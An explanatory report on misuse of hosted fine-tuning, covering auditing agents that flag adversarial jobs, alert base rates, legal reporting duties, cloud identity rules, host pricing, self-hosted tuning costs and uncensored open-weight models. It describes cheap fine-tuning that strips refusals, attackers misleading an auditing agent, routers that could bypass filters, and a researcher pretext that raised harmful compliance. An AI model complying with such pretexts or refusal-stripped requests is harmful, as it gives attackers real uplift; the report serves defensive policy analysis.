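Some false alarms had a real basis. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't much use. Ordinary tuning can weaken refusals, so the agent may have judged a model's behaviour correctly and misread only the customer's intent. In other cases the agent misunderstood the task, as when it gave the protein model high scores because it mistook the training data for false medical information.

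Errors fell when the researchers had ten agents audit a model separately, then gave their reports to another agent, which could investigate further. When the agents used only the training examples and the models' answers to their questions, this method caught 49.4% of adversarial cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent.

A single audit with those two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 cost of the average tuning job in the study. The ten-agent version would presumably cost at least ten times as much. The expense is harder to justify for small jobs. Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 on the job that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so a $1 audit would have cost more than five times as much as the training.

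Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model, and a newer one might do better. Attackers could also adapt, for example by writing training data that misleads the agent. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect a more skilled attacker might succeed.

### Which hosts could run such an audit

Before the customer starts using the tuned model, the agent needs access to that model, the base model and the training data. OpenAI and Microsoft have all three for the closed models they tune. Together AI has them for ordinary file-upload jobs, Fireworks AI has them for managed jobs, and Amazon should have them for managed tuning on Bedrock. Companies with this access don't necessarily run this kind of audit, and the study included no jobs on open-weight hosts.

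On Tinker, Thinking Machines would have to save each batch of data for the agent and audit the model during training. Schulman, one of the study's three authors, works at Thinking Machines, so the company presumably knows about the method, but it doesn't mention using it in its published documents.

A host that receives finished weights has no training data to give the agent. It could still question the model and run the fixed test, but these were among the weakest options in the study. A company that only rents out GPUs normally has nothing to audit.

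### What an alert is worth

As an illustration, suppose that a host runs 10,000 jobs, of which 50 are malicious, and that its detector catches 90% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It raises 45 correct alerts and 199 false ones, so only 45 of its 244 alerts, about 18%, are right. In general, the share of alerts that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

where π is the share of jobs that are malicious, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. With the auditing agent's rates of 56.2% and 1%, the same host would get about 28 correct alerts and 100 false ones. A slightly larger share of its alerts would be right, about 22%, but 22 malicious jobs would get through instead of five.

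A second check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. If the host ran another detector with the same 90% and 2% rates on the 244 flagged jobs, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 41 malicious jobs and four harmless ones would remain flagged. Real detectors are unlikely to be so independent. For example, both could easily wrongly flag a dataset of hate speech meant for training a model to write rebuttals.

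An alert is therefore a good reason for a person to review the job or ask the customer about it, but not for the platform to close the account automatically. In the example, automatic closure would shut out about four legitimate customers for each malicious one, assuming each customer ran one job.

### Where a finding can go

The simplest response is to stop the job, withhold the model or suspend the account. The specialist platforms' terms allow suspension without proof of a crime. These steps protect the host's service, but the customer may then go to a competitor.

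A host could warn other hosts about a harmful adapter by sharing its fingerprint, the payment details or a description of the method. Sharing a customer's identity is riskier than sharing a fingerprint or a description, because a false alarm at one company could then shut an innocent customer out of several.

Reporting to the police is more complicated. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's statement *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, the Stored Communications Act prohibits cloud providers from giving the US government a subscriber's email address, phone number or payment details without a subpoena or other legal process. The Act's exceptions include emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, so a host that found plans for an imminent attack could probably report them at once. If it found a model for writing phishing emails,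 it might need to keep the evidence and wait for a formal request, which would be difficult if its own policy required deleting the records within 30 days.

Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code requires online service providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to law enforcement. Providers must also preserve what they reported for a year. The duty probably applies to a fine-tuning host, since it covers companies that store or process data for the public.

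The law doesn't require providers to search for this material, so a host that never examines its customers' files will rarely learn anything it has to report. The reporting duty also mainly covers images and video, so it could apply to a dataset for tuning an image model but probably not to a file of written stories, even if the host's terms prohibited them.

There is little public evidence of how hosts use these options. Thinking Machines recommends studying patterns of misuse before a model's full release, but its essay doesn't describe any misuse of Tinker. It is unclear whether any other host has published a case in which it caught a customer misusing fine-tuning.

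### Identifying foreign cloud customers

The customer's account may be the only useful trace of activity on a rented GPU, and it is worthless if the name is false. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It was acting on Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which required it to draft identity rules, and Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which extended the effort to foreign customers who train large AI models. According to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department had already asked for public comments on the first order in September 2021.

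The text is available in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). (KYC stands for "know your customer", a term from banking.) Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which they will use the service
- the means and source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
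- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with dates and times
- for a company, the people who own or control it

The provider would also have to verify the customer's identity and keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. It generally couldn't share those records, but it could share threat information with other US providers, which would give them some official support for warning each other about dangerous customers.

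The proposal applies more clearly to rented GPUs than to hosted fine-tuning. It covers services on which customers can run software that is "not predefined", including their own operating systems and applications. A virtual machine clearly qualifies. A service that accepts a training file and runs its own code probably doesn't, and Tinker is debatable because the customer's script runs on the customer's computer. The rule could therefore add an identity check where providers see least of what customers do, without changing how specialist fine-tuning platforms sign up customers.

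A separate duty would apply when a provider learned that a foreign customer might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal defines training as any process by which a model learns from data, which seems to include fine-tuning. But the models covered would generally have at least tens of billions of parameters, and Commerce would set the technical conditions later. Fine-tuning a large open-weight model might therefore trigger the duty, but fine-tuning one with 8 billion parameters probably wouldn't.

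CDT supported the aim of stopping malicious use of cloud services but objected to much of the method. It argued that reporting customers to the government in this way would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, and that storing so much personal data might break European privacy law. Americans would be affected too, because providers would need documents or other information to confirm that customers weren't foreign.

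The comment period on the proposal ended on 29 April 2024, and Commerce doesn't appear to have finalised or withdrawn the rule since. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) still gave its status as "processing consultation" in December 2025, and AGORA still listed it as proposed in May 2026. President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the training reports but left the earlier order on customer identity in place.

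The US government has introduced customer checks through its export controls on chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip sales to China but requires the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that a broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Under that rule, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to data centers outside the US that provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are based in China, Macau and certain other countries, or owned by companies based there.

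According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data center checks its customers' ownership, to show that they didn't knowingly break the rule. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress hasn't passed.

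These checks would rarely catch someone making a harmful tuned model. The license requirement starts at the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues used only two H200s when they tried to undo their data filter. The rule also concerns who owns the customer, not what the customer is training. It could still affect hosts indirectly because it covers access through intermediaries. A tuning platform that rents machines from an overseas data center might have to identify its own customers.

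## Price competition and permissiveness among hosts

Safety checks cost a host money and can drive away customers, so a host in a crowded market may be tempted to skip them. The market for open-weight models is crowded. Any company with enough GPUs can offer gpt-oss-120b because OpenAI has published its weights, and in June 2026 the price-comparison site LLM Reference listed 14 providers.

### Why customers can switch easily

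Two hosts running the same weights should give much the same answers, but they can differ in speed, reliability and how coarsely they round the weights to save memory. According to Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026), Together AI has sold some models at three levels of precision, each with its own price. Morph is a competing host, so its comparisons aren't neutral.

Changing hosts takes little work. LM Market Cap's *Together AI Pricing* explains that a developer can switch an application from OpenAI to Together AI by changing the web address and access key. Nebius' *Make AI work for you*, which announced the cloud company's fine-tuning service, also promises compatibility with OpenAI's software.

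Routing services make switching easier still. A customer sends every request to a router such as OpenRouter, which passes it to Together AI or another host and adds a small markup, according to Morph. If one host is down, the router can use another. This could also weaken a host's filter, because a router that treated a blocked request as a failure might send it to a host with no filter.

Customers need a tuned model's weights to move it to another host. Together AI advertises this access on its *Fine-Tuning* page, promising models that are "100% yours". Oumi, another tuning platform, includes only one download a month in its $25 monthly plan.

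### What tuning and serving cost

Hosts charge very similar prices to tune a small model such as Qwen3-8B, which Together AI uses in its introductory tutorial. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists Tinker's rate for that model, and Oumi and Together AI list rates for models of its size. Wyse's *Fireworks AI pricing, features, company info, and alternatives* lists Fireworks AI's lowest rate in April 2026, and CostBench's *Predibase vs Fireworks AI Pricing (2026)* lists the lowest rate at Predibase, another tuning platform.

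More hosts publish a price for serving gpt-oss-120b, including those in Together AI's *Available models*, Nebius' *Token Factory pricing* and DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing*.

| Host | Tuning a model the size of Qwen3-8B, per million tokens | Bill for 10 million training tokens | Serving gpt-oss-120b, per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | $0.44 (Nov 2026) | $4.40 | Not compared |
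| Together AI | $0.48 (July 2026) | $4.80 | $0.15 / $0.60 (Oct 2026) |
| Oumi | $0.49 (Nov 2026) | $4.90 | $0.15 / $0.60 (Nov 2026) |
| Fireworks AI | From $0.50 (Apr 2026) | From $5.00 | $0.15 / $0.60 (Nov 2026) |
| Predibase | From $0.50 (2026) | From $5.00 | Not found |
| Nebius | Not found | Not found | $0.15 / $0.60 (Jan 2026) |
| DigitalOcean | Not found | Not found | $0.10 / $0.70 (undated) |

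The lowest and highest fine-tuning bills differ by only 60 cents. Oumi counts training tokens as the dataset size times the number of epochs, so this job could be a two-million-token dataset trained for five epochs. Together AI also counts validation tokens and charges at least $4.00 for most jobs. Together AI's bill could be higher for Qwen3-8B itself because, according to Morph, some Qwen models have separate rates.

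Prices vary more for large models. The same job on gpt-oss-120b would cost $7.37 on Tinker, but $60 at Oumi's rate for models of that size. Thinking Machines bases Tinker's price on the number of parameters active for each token, about five billion of gpt-oss-120b's 117 billion, while Oumi uses the total.

Some hosts' prices match exactly. The six models that appear under the same name on both Together AI's October list and Fireworks AI's November list have the same input and output prices on each. Fireworks AI and Thinking Machines also charge the same to train several models, including $4.103 per million tokens for Qwen3.8-27B. One company may have copied the other's price.

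Hosts with matching prices may still make good profits, since they may be copying each other to avoid a price war. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* estimates that serving gpt-oss-120b on Nvidia's GB200 machines costs $0.03 per million tokens at one common speed. Four hosts in the table charge five times that for input and 20 times for output. The estimate assumes a very large operator, so smaller hosts probably pay more, but some hosts may be able to afford safety checks without raising prices.

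### What checks would add to the bill

In July 2026, Together AI charged $0.20 per million tokens for Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies text as safe or harmful, according to Morph. A host needs to screen each example only once, however many epochs the customer trains for. If *m* is the moderation price, *p* the tuning price and *E* the number of epochs, screening costs this share of the tuning bill:

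$$\frac{m}{pE}$$

Screening the job of 10 million training tokens costs $2.00 if the customer trains for one epoch and $0.40 for five.

| Job of 10 million training tokens | Tuning bill | Screening share, one epoch | Screening share, five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model at Together AI | $4.80 | 42% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B on Tinker | $41.03 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 on Tinker | $145.80 | 1.4% | 0.3% |

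Customers would probably notice a 42% increase in a market where competitors' prices differ by cents. But 42% is close to the worst case, which is a small model trained once on a large file. A host that ran the moderation model on its own machines would probably pay less than the list price, though the instructions sent with each example would add some tokens.

A job meant to remove refusals can be much smaller. Training on 100,000 tokens would cost about five cents at Together AI's ordinary rate, but the company charges at least $4.00. Screening the job would cost at most two cents, so the host could easily afford to check the kind of small job that Qi and colleagues used against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

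Testing the finished model can also be cheap. At Tinker's rates for running the model and Together AI's rate for moderation, a host would spend about nine cents to send a tuned Qwen3-8B 330 harmful requests of 100 tokens each and get 300-token answers. The more thorough audit by Egler and colleagues cost about $1, which would add roughly a fifth to Together AI's $4.80 bill.

The checks needn't add much delay either. Together AI already validates a file before it estimates the price, so it could screen the content then. A test after training would add some minutes, which matters most to developers who run many short experiments in a row.

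Wrongly rejecting customers could cost much more than the checks themselves. If *s* is the cost of a check, *f* the share of harmless jobs it rejects and *L* the profit lost when a rejected customer leaves, the expected cost per harmless job is

$$s + fL$$

If a check costs $2.00 and has a 1% false-alarm rate, the lost customers cost more than the screening once *L* exceeds $200. A customer who rents a dedicated H100 at Together AI to serve a tuned model spends $200 in about 36 hours at the July price of $5.49 an hour, though only part of that is profit. Together AI also refunds failed jobs in full, including completed training steps. If it treated a failed safety test the same way, it would have to absorb the cost of training.

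Many customers who want fewer restrictions have legitimate reasons. Researchers whose hate-speech and political datasets OpenAI rejected would probably value a host that accepted those datasets. OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve tuning may lead more such customers to use open-weight hosts.

### Whether competition makes hosts permissive

Some companies advertise fewer restrictions. Venice.ai, which launched in 2024, has marketed itself from the start as a private and uncensored way to use AI, mainly through open-weight models, so it isn't an example of a host loosening its rules because a competitor cut prices. Competition could still have influenced that choice, since a company selling the same models as everyone else needs some way to stand out.

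Nebius' January 2026 price list included Hermes 4, a family of tuned Llama models that its developer, Nous Research, promotes as less likely to refuse requests. Nebius charged the same for the 405-billion-parameter version as for Meta's Llama model of that size.

Fireworks AI advertises "zero data retention by default" next to its security certifications and its support for US health-privacy rules. The policy looks aimed at hospitals and other businesses with confidential data, but it would also benefit someone misusing a model.

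Competition for new customers may also make hosts less careful about who signs up. Fireworks AI tells customers they can start training without a credit card. Oumi offers $25 in free credit to people who register with a personal email address and $50 to those who use a corporate one. Even $25 would pay for five of the jobs in the price table, and the host would have no payment details to help it trace the customer. However, Oumi doesn't advertise downloads on its free plan, so the customer would probably have to use the tuned model on Oumi's platform.

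If price competition makes hosts permissive, they might loosen their terms after cutting prices. Hosts competed somewhat on price in the early days of hosted tuning. When Fireworks AI launched its service, it advertised lower rates than competitors, which it said charged $1 per million training tokens for smaller models. By September 2024, Fireworks AI charged $0.50 for models of up to 16 billion parameters. It is unclear whether the company or its competitors changed their terms in response.

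More recent prices offer little chance to test the idea because several have risen. Huynh (2026) reported in *Tinker Model Pricing* that the price of training Qwen3-8B on Tinker would rise from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens in July. Fireworks AI raised the hourly price of a dedicated H100 from $6 in April to $8 in November. Over the same period, changes to its terms reportedly gave it more power to suspend accounts.

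Comparing companies doesn't show whether price competition makes hosts more permissive, either. Competition could explain why specialist platforms don't describe checks like OpenAI's, but another possible reason is that an open-weight host gains less from a check, since a rejected customer can go elsewhere. Competition also hasn't eliminated safeguards everywhere. Microsoft still filters most serverless open models, even though customers can get many of them from hosts that don't advertise a filter.

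A host dropping a check after losing customers to a competitor would be much stronger evidence, as would internal messages showing that a host avoided checks for fear of losing customers. No such case appears to be public.

### Commercial pressure to restrict misuse

Payment companies can force a site to change its rules, as they did with Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In April 2025, Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content, partly to satisfy payment companies, but its card processor still cut it off in May. That month, Civitai banned content depicting real people and told users it had to do so to continue talks with new payment partners.

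Payment companies are likely to put less pressure on a tuning platform than they put on Civitai. Civitai's models and images were public, so a payment company could see what it objected to, whereas a customer's tuned model is usually private. The Civitai dispute also concerned sexual content and real people's likenesses, so it gives little reason to expect a payment company to ask Together AI how it screens for malware.

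Business customers can refuse to use a host until it meets their standards. Stanford, for example, has not approved Together AI or Tinker for its data because it has no agreement with either company, according to Stanford RCpedia. Such rules mainly protect the customer's data and may lead a host to keep fewer of the records that could reveal misuse.

Cloud partners have more direct influence. Fireworks AI sells through Microsoft Foundry, where customers can count purchases towards their existing Azure spending commitments. It also sells through AWS Marketplace, according to AWS's *Fireworks AI (Pay-As-You-Go)*. Losing either channel would hurt the company, so Microsoft or Amazon could probably insist on stricter safeguards. So far, though, Microsoft's default guardrail on Foundry doesn't require Fireworks AI to add one for customers who buy directly from Fireworks AI.

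Legal risk and reputation also give hosts reasons to act. Together AI can suspend customers over a credible risk of liability, which suggests that it takes that risk seriously. Nebius directs customers who tune Llama models to Meta's acceptable use policies, but it also lists a DeepSeek model under the permissive MIT licence. It is unclear how far a court would hold a host responsible for a customer's tuned model. If responsibility depended on what the host knew, a cautious host might stop serving a harmful model once someone reported it, but prefer not to search for others.

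## What it takes to tune the same weights without a host

A customer turned away by every host could still download an open-weight model and tune it without one. For a small model, this takes a gaming PC or a few dollars of rented computing. Tuning the largest models takes machines that rent for tens of dollars an hour or more, and people who know how to run them. Someone who only wants a model without refusals may not need to tune at all, because thousands of modified models are already online.

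### How much memory a tuning job needs

A GPU works fastest on weights in its own memory, so the size of the model largely determines the hardware. If a model has *P* parameters and each takes up *b* bits, the weights alone need

$$M = \frac{P\,b}{8}\ \text{bytes}$$

Many developers release weights at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding them to 4 bits cuts the memory they take up by three quarters, though it can make the model less accurate.

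Training needs more memory than this. The software must also store intermediate results from each layer and a gradient for every weight it changes. Common training methods also keep two running averages for each of those weights. Changing all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits therefore takes at least 64 GB, four times as much as the weights alone. Training an adapter avoids most of this extra memory use because the base model's weights stay fixed.

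Unsloth, which makes a free library for fine-tuning, lists the minimum memory needed to train adapters on models of various sizes. For models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, the minimum is about 17% more than the weights take up. The estimates below add the same 17% for sizes that aren't on the list.

| Parameters | Weights alone, 4 / 16 bits | Training an adapter, 4 / 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
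| 8 billion | 4 / 16 GB | 6 / 22 GB |
| 70 billion | 35 / 140 GB | 41 / 164 GB |
| 120 billion | 60 / 240 GB | 65 GB for gpt-oss-120b / about 280 GB (estimate) |
| 405 billion | 203 / 810 GB | 237 / 950 GB |
| 975 billion (Inkling) | 488 / 1,950 GB | About 570 / 2,280 GB (estimates) |

These are minimums, and some models need more. The 65 GB figure comes from Unsloth (2025), which also trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b in 14 GB, which fits on the free version of Google Colab. Maeda, an intern at the software company Fixstars, reports tuning gpt-oss-120b on a single workstation GPU. One person can therefore tune a fairly large model without a cluster.

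### Money and time

The 22 GB needed for an 8-billion-parameter model just fits on an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the card's median rental price at $0.48 an hour in November 2026. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed the same card at $0.89 an hour on 2 December. The table multiplies Runpod's December single-GPU prices by the number of GPUs needed.

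| Task | Hardware | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Train an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model, 16 bits | One RTX 4090 | $0.89 |
| Train an adapter for gpt-oss-120b, 4 bits | One H100 | $4.39 |
| Train an adapter for a 120-billion-parameter model, 16 bits | Four H100s | $17.56 |
| Run Inkling, 4 bits | Eight H200s | $42.32 |
| Run Inkling, 16 bits | Eight B300s | $83.92 |

The last two rows are based on Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), which lists hardware for running the model but not for tuning it. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total, so they could probably also train an adapter at 4 bits. At 16 bits, the estimated 2,280 GB would almost fill eight B300s, so a real job would probably need a second machine.

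Prices differ widely between rental companies. In early November, Sarı found H200s for $2.09 to $13.78 an hour. Prices have also risen. In March 2025, a machine with eight H100s in Ohio cost $31.46 an hour to reserve, according to an example in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. By August 2026 it cost $41.53, about a third more. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in H100 rents as demand for AI models outran supply. The newest chips can be hard to get at any price. Sarı could confirm that only 10% of B300 listings were available, compared with 57% for the RTX 4090.

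Tuning a small model on rented GPUs still costs very little. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 305 million tokens for 17 hours on two H200s to try to undo their data filter, a run that would cost about $180 at Runpod's December price. At the same speed, a 10-million-token job would take 33 minutes and cost about $6, close to the $5 or so that hosts charge. The renter also pays while installing software and fixing mistakes, which could easily take longer than the training. Someone who already owns a suitable GPU pays only for electricity.

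### Skill at the largest sizes

A beginner can tune a small model with a free notebook that someone else has written and tested. A trillion-parameter model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the software has to split it across several and use them all efficiently, which is much harder.

A developer who posts on Hacker News as addiefoote8 described what this involved for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model of about that size from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The developer's team decided that Hugging Face's software would be too messy and adapted another open-source library instead. Their first version processed 125 tokens a second on a machine with eight H200s, and a series of improvements raised that to 6,660 on the same machine.

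Training on 10 million tokens would take 22 hours with the slow version and cost about $940 at Runpod's price for eight H200s. With the fast version, it would take 25 minutes and cost about $18. The team planned to publish its code, which it claimed was cheaper per token than anything on the market, including Tinker. This is the team's own account, and it leaves out the cost of the engineers' time.

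Slow code matters much less for a job that only removes refusals, because that job can be very small. Even at 125 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens would take 13 minutes and cost about $9. The harder part is getting software for a model this large to work at all.

Other instructions for Kimi models require far more hardware. *Finetune Kimi K2.5 VL in NeMo Automodel* gives a recipe that runs on 32 machines with eight H100s each. At Runpod's cluster rate, those 256 GPUs would cost about $1,226 an hour. Runpod rents clusters of up to 64 GPUs without a commitment, so a customer who wanted 256 would have to talk to its sales team. NVIDIA publishes NeMo as free, open-source software.

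Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is larger still. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits. Applied Compute's *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* describes how the company, which trains models for customers, had to redesign parts of its system to tune the model efficiently. An individual would struggle to do the same from scratch but wouldn't have to, because there is open-source software for running the model and training it by reinforcement learning. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced this software, developed with help from Moonshot AI and NVIDIA, on the day the weights were published.

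A host removes most of this work. Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours* advertises tuning the model as "a one-line change", though the service was in private preview. If a host refused someone, they would lose little convenience in tuning an 8-billion-parameter model but a great deal in tuning Kimi K3.

### What the rental company sees

Someone who rents GPUs still depends on a company, but that company normally sees little beyond the account and the bill. Runpod advertises "direct control" over the storage and software on a rented GPU. The bill for a small job reveals almost nothing, since half an hour on an RTX 4090 costs under 50 cents. An order for 256 H100s would be more noticeable, but it is still well below the roughly 750 chips at which the US licence requirement for overseas data centres begins. Someone who uses their own GPU leaves no rental record.

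Thinking Machines Lab recommends running a filter such as Llama Guard alongside Inkling because the model sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play or made indirectly, but a self-hoster can leave the filter out.

### Models that others have already modified

People have been removing refusals from open-weight models and sharing the results for years. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counts 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original, most of them made by other people. The monthly number of new originals rose from about 89 before November 2025 to about 338 afterwards.

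About 41% of the entries have 3 to 8 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of such a model take up 1.5 to 4 GB, so many ordinary laptops can run it. The user needs no training data or knowledge of fine-tuning.

The copies make these models hard to withdraw. One account that had published 936 of them disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data, but 10a Labs reports that copies remain elsewhere. However, three accounts made 52% of all the copies, so Hugging Face could remove much of the supply on its site by acting against a few uploaders.

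The counts are approximate because 10a Labs used GPT-5 to classify the repositories, and no person checked a sample of its decisions. The counts also don't measure how many people used the models, since some may have had thousands of downloads and others none.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That makes about 179 million downloads in total, but a few popular models pull the average up. The tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least 14% of the total. One person or automated system can also download the same model many times, and many users only want adult fiction or a model that lectures them less. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models as unsuitable for some audiences.

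Removing refusals doesn't always work completely. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which modified models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

Venice.ai, which markets uncensored AI, commissioned its own modified version of a Mistral model, and other people republished it in 73 compressed copies. The company also sells access to uncensored models through its API, one of them for $0.20 per million input tokens, so some users don't need to download anything. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because they could serve honest or harmful purposes.

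### Testing modified models on terrorist requests

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a pilot test of what models will do for someone planning an attack. The London non-profit put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Two of the open models were versions that other people had modified to remove refusals.

Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up. Some prompts stated a harmful purpose, some gave no purpose, and others claimed the user was a researcher. The scoring covered whether the model complied and whether its answer offered "uplift", meaning useful help beyond what the person could easily find through a web search.

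The two modified models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% opened with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave usable uplift. Claiming to be a researcher raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content of the request was the same.

Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused roughly 80% of requests about explosives but only around a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms.

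The two modified models can't account for most of the uplift. If each model received the same number of prompts, these two produced about 7% of the responses. Even if all of those responses gave uplift, the other 25 models must have supplied more than three quarters of the total. Some people planning harm may therefore be able to get help from an ordinary model by giving a plausible excuse, without tuning it or using a modified one.

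The pilot is weak evidence about modified models in general because it tested only two, with roughly 92 responses each if the prompts were evenly divided. The researchers also tested the standard versions of both, but the press release doesn't give their compliance rates, so it is unclear how much the modification changed compliance. A compliance rate also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, since a small model could agree to every request and still get the chemistry wrong.

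Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because a real user could rephrase a question or keep asking. That is reasonable for models that still refuse some requests, but persistence can't increase compliance in a model that already complies with every request. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation lists, so the results could change once it tests the rest.

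## Whether hosted safeguards reduce misuse

Someone who is turned away by every host can still tune an open-weight model alone, or download one that somebody else has modified. This suggests a simple argument that safeguards at hosts are pointless:

1. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.
2. A customer whom a host turns away can therefore tune the same weights somewhere else.
3. A customer who can do this will do it.
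4. So turning customers away prevents no misuse.

The third premise is easy to overlook, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Who can go elsewhere

The first premise is true of Qwen and gpt-oss because they are open-weight models. It is false of GPT-4.1, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, though a customer rejected by OpenAI might be satisfied with an open-weight model of similar ability.

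The second premise depends on the model's size and the customer's skill and budget, since only small models are cheap and easy to fine-tune alone. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements, of how likely a rejected customer is to get a harmful fine-tuned model of each size without a host.

| Rejected customer | 8 billion parameters | About 120 billion | About a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
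| No technical skill, almost no money | Likely, by downloading a modified model | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Can follow a tutorial, has about $100 | Very likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Experienced engineer, has thousands of dollars | Very likely | Very likely | Likely |

Hosted tuning is harder to replace for jobs that depend on the customer's own data. Someone who only wants a model that doesn't refuse can pick from thousands that are already online, but a fraudster who wants a model to imitate a particular company director has to tune one on that person's stolen emails.

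The third premise is that some people won't persist after a safeguard blocks them. A person who has planned a crime for months will probably spend a weekend learning to use a rented GPU, but a teenager who wants to harass a classmate may lose interest after one rejection. Others will settle for a harmful but less capable model, such as a modified 8-billion-parameter model when they wanted a much larger one.

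The argument is therefore strong for small models and skilled people, and much weaker for large models and beginners.

### Counting the misuse a check prevents

A simple formula shows how these factors combine:

$$\text{misuse prevented} = N \times s \times d \times (1 - r)$$

*N* is the number of people who would misuse a tuned model, and *s* is the share of them who try hosted tuning. The host stops a share *d* of those who try, and a share *r* of the people it stops succeed elsewhere.

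Suppose that *N* is 1,000, *s* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.7, so the host stops 280 people. If 80% of them succeed elsewhere (*r* = 0.8), the check prevents 56 cases of misuse. If 30% do (*r* = 0.3), it prevents 196. The sceptical argument amounts to the claim that *r* equals one, in which case the check prevents no misuse, however good it is.

Better detection prevents few additional cases when *r* is high. Raising *d* from 0.7 to 0.9 in the first case would prevent only 16 more. Lowering *r* from 0.8 to 0.6 would prevent 56 more, but a single host has little influence over *r*.

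The value of *r* also depends on what other hosts do. If Together AI alone screened its jobs, the check could be nearly useless, because a rejected customer could send the same file to a competitor within minutes for about the same price. The same check could be useful if every host ran it, because the customer would then have to self-host.

The formula gives everyone equal weight, which can make a check look more effective than it is. Suppose the 400 people who try hosted tuning are 300 beginners and 100 experts. The host stops 80% of the beginners and 40% of the experts, a total of 280 people. Of those stopped, 20% of the beginners and 90% of the experts succeed elsewhere. The check again prevents 196 cases, but 192 of them involve beginners. If each expert would do ten times as much harm as a beginner, the check prevents 49% of the cases but only about 18% of the harm.

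Nobody has measured any of the four quantities for hosted tuning. The closest figure for *d* is the 56% detection rate of Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, which is a poor guide to detection on the jobs that real customers submit. For *N*, download counts of modified models don't record what people did with them. To estimate *r*, a researcher would have to follow rejected customers after they left, and many of those customers would have good reason to hide.

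The formula also leaves out deterrence. Some people may never submit a harmful job because they know the host has their payment details and might read the file. A visible check could lead them to give up, which would be an extra benefit, or to use their own hardware instead. In the second case, the host would block fewer jobs and might wrongly conclude that misuse had fallen.

### What happened when police shut down rented cyberattack services

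Some of the best evidence on displacement comes from police action against "booters", websites that rent out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need almost no skill. Like hosted tuning, booters give people a capability they might struggle to build themselves.

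Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied two waves of police seizures of booters' web addresses, in December 2022 and May 2023. Police redirected visitors to a warning page that the researchers hosted, which let the researchers see who arrived. They also used four datasets on attacks. Some of the researchers had helped the police identify active booters beforehand.

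| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | No clear change |

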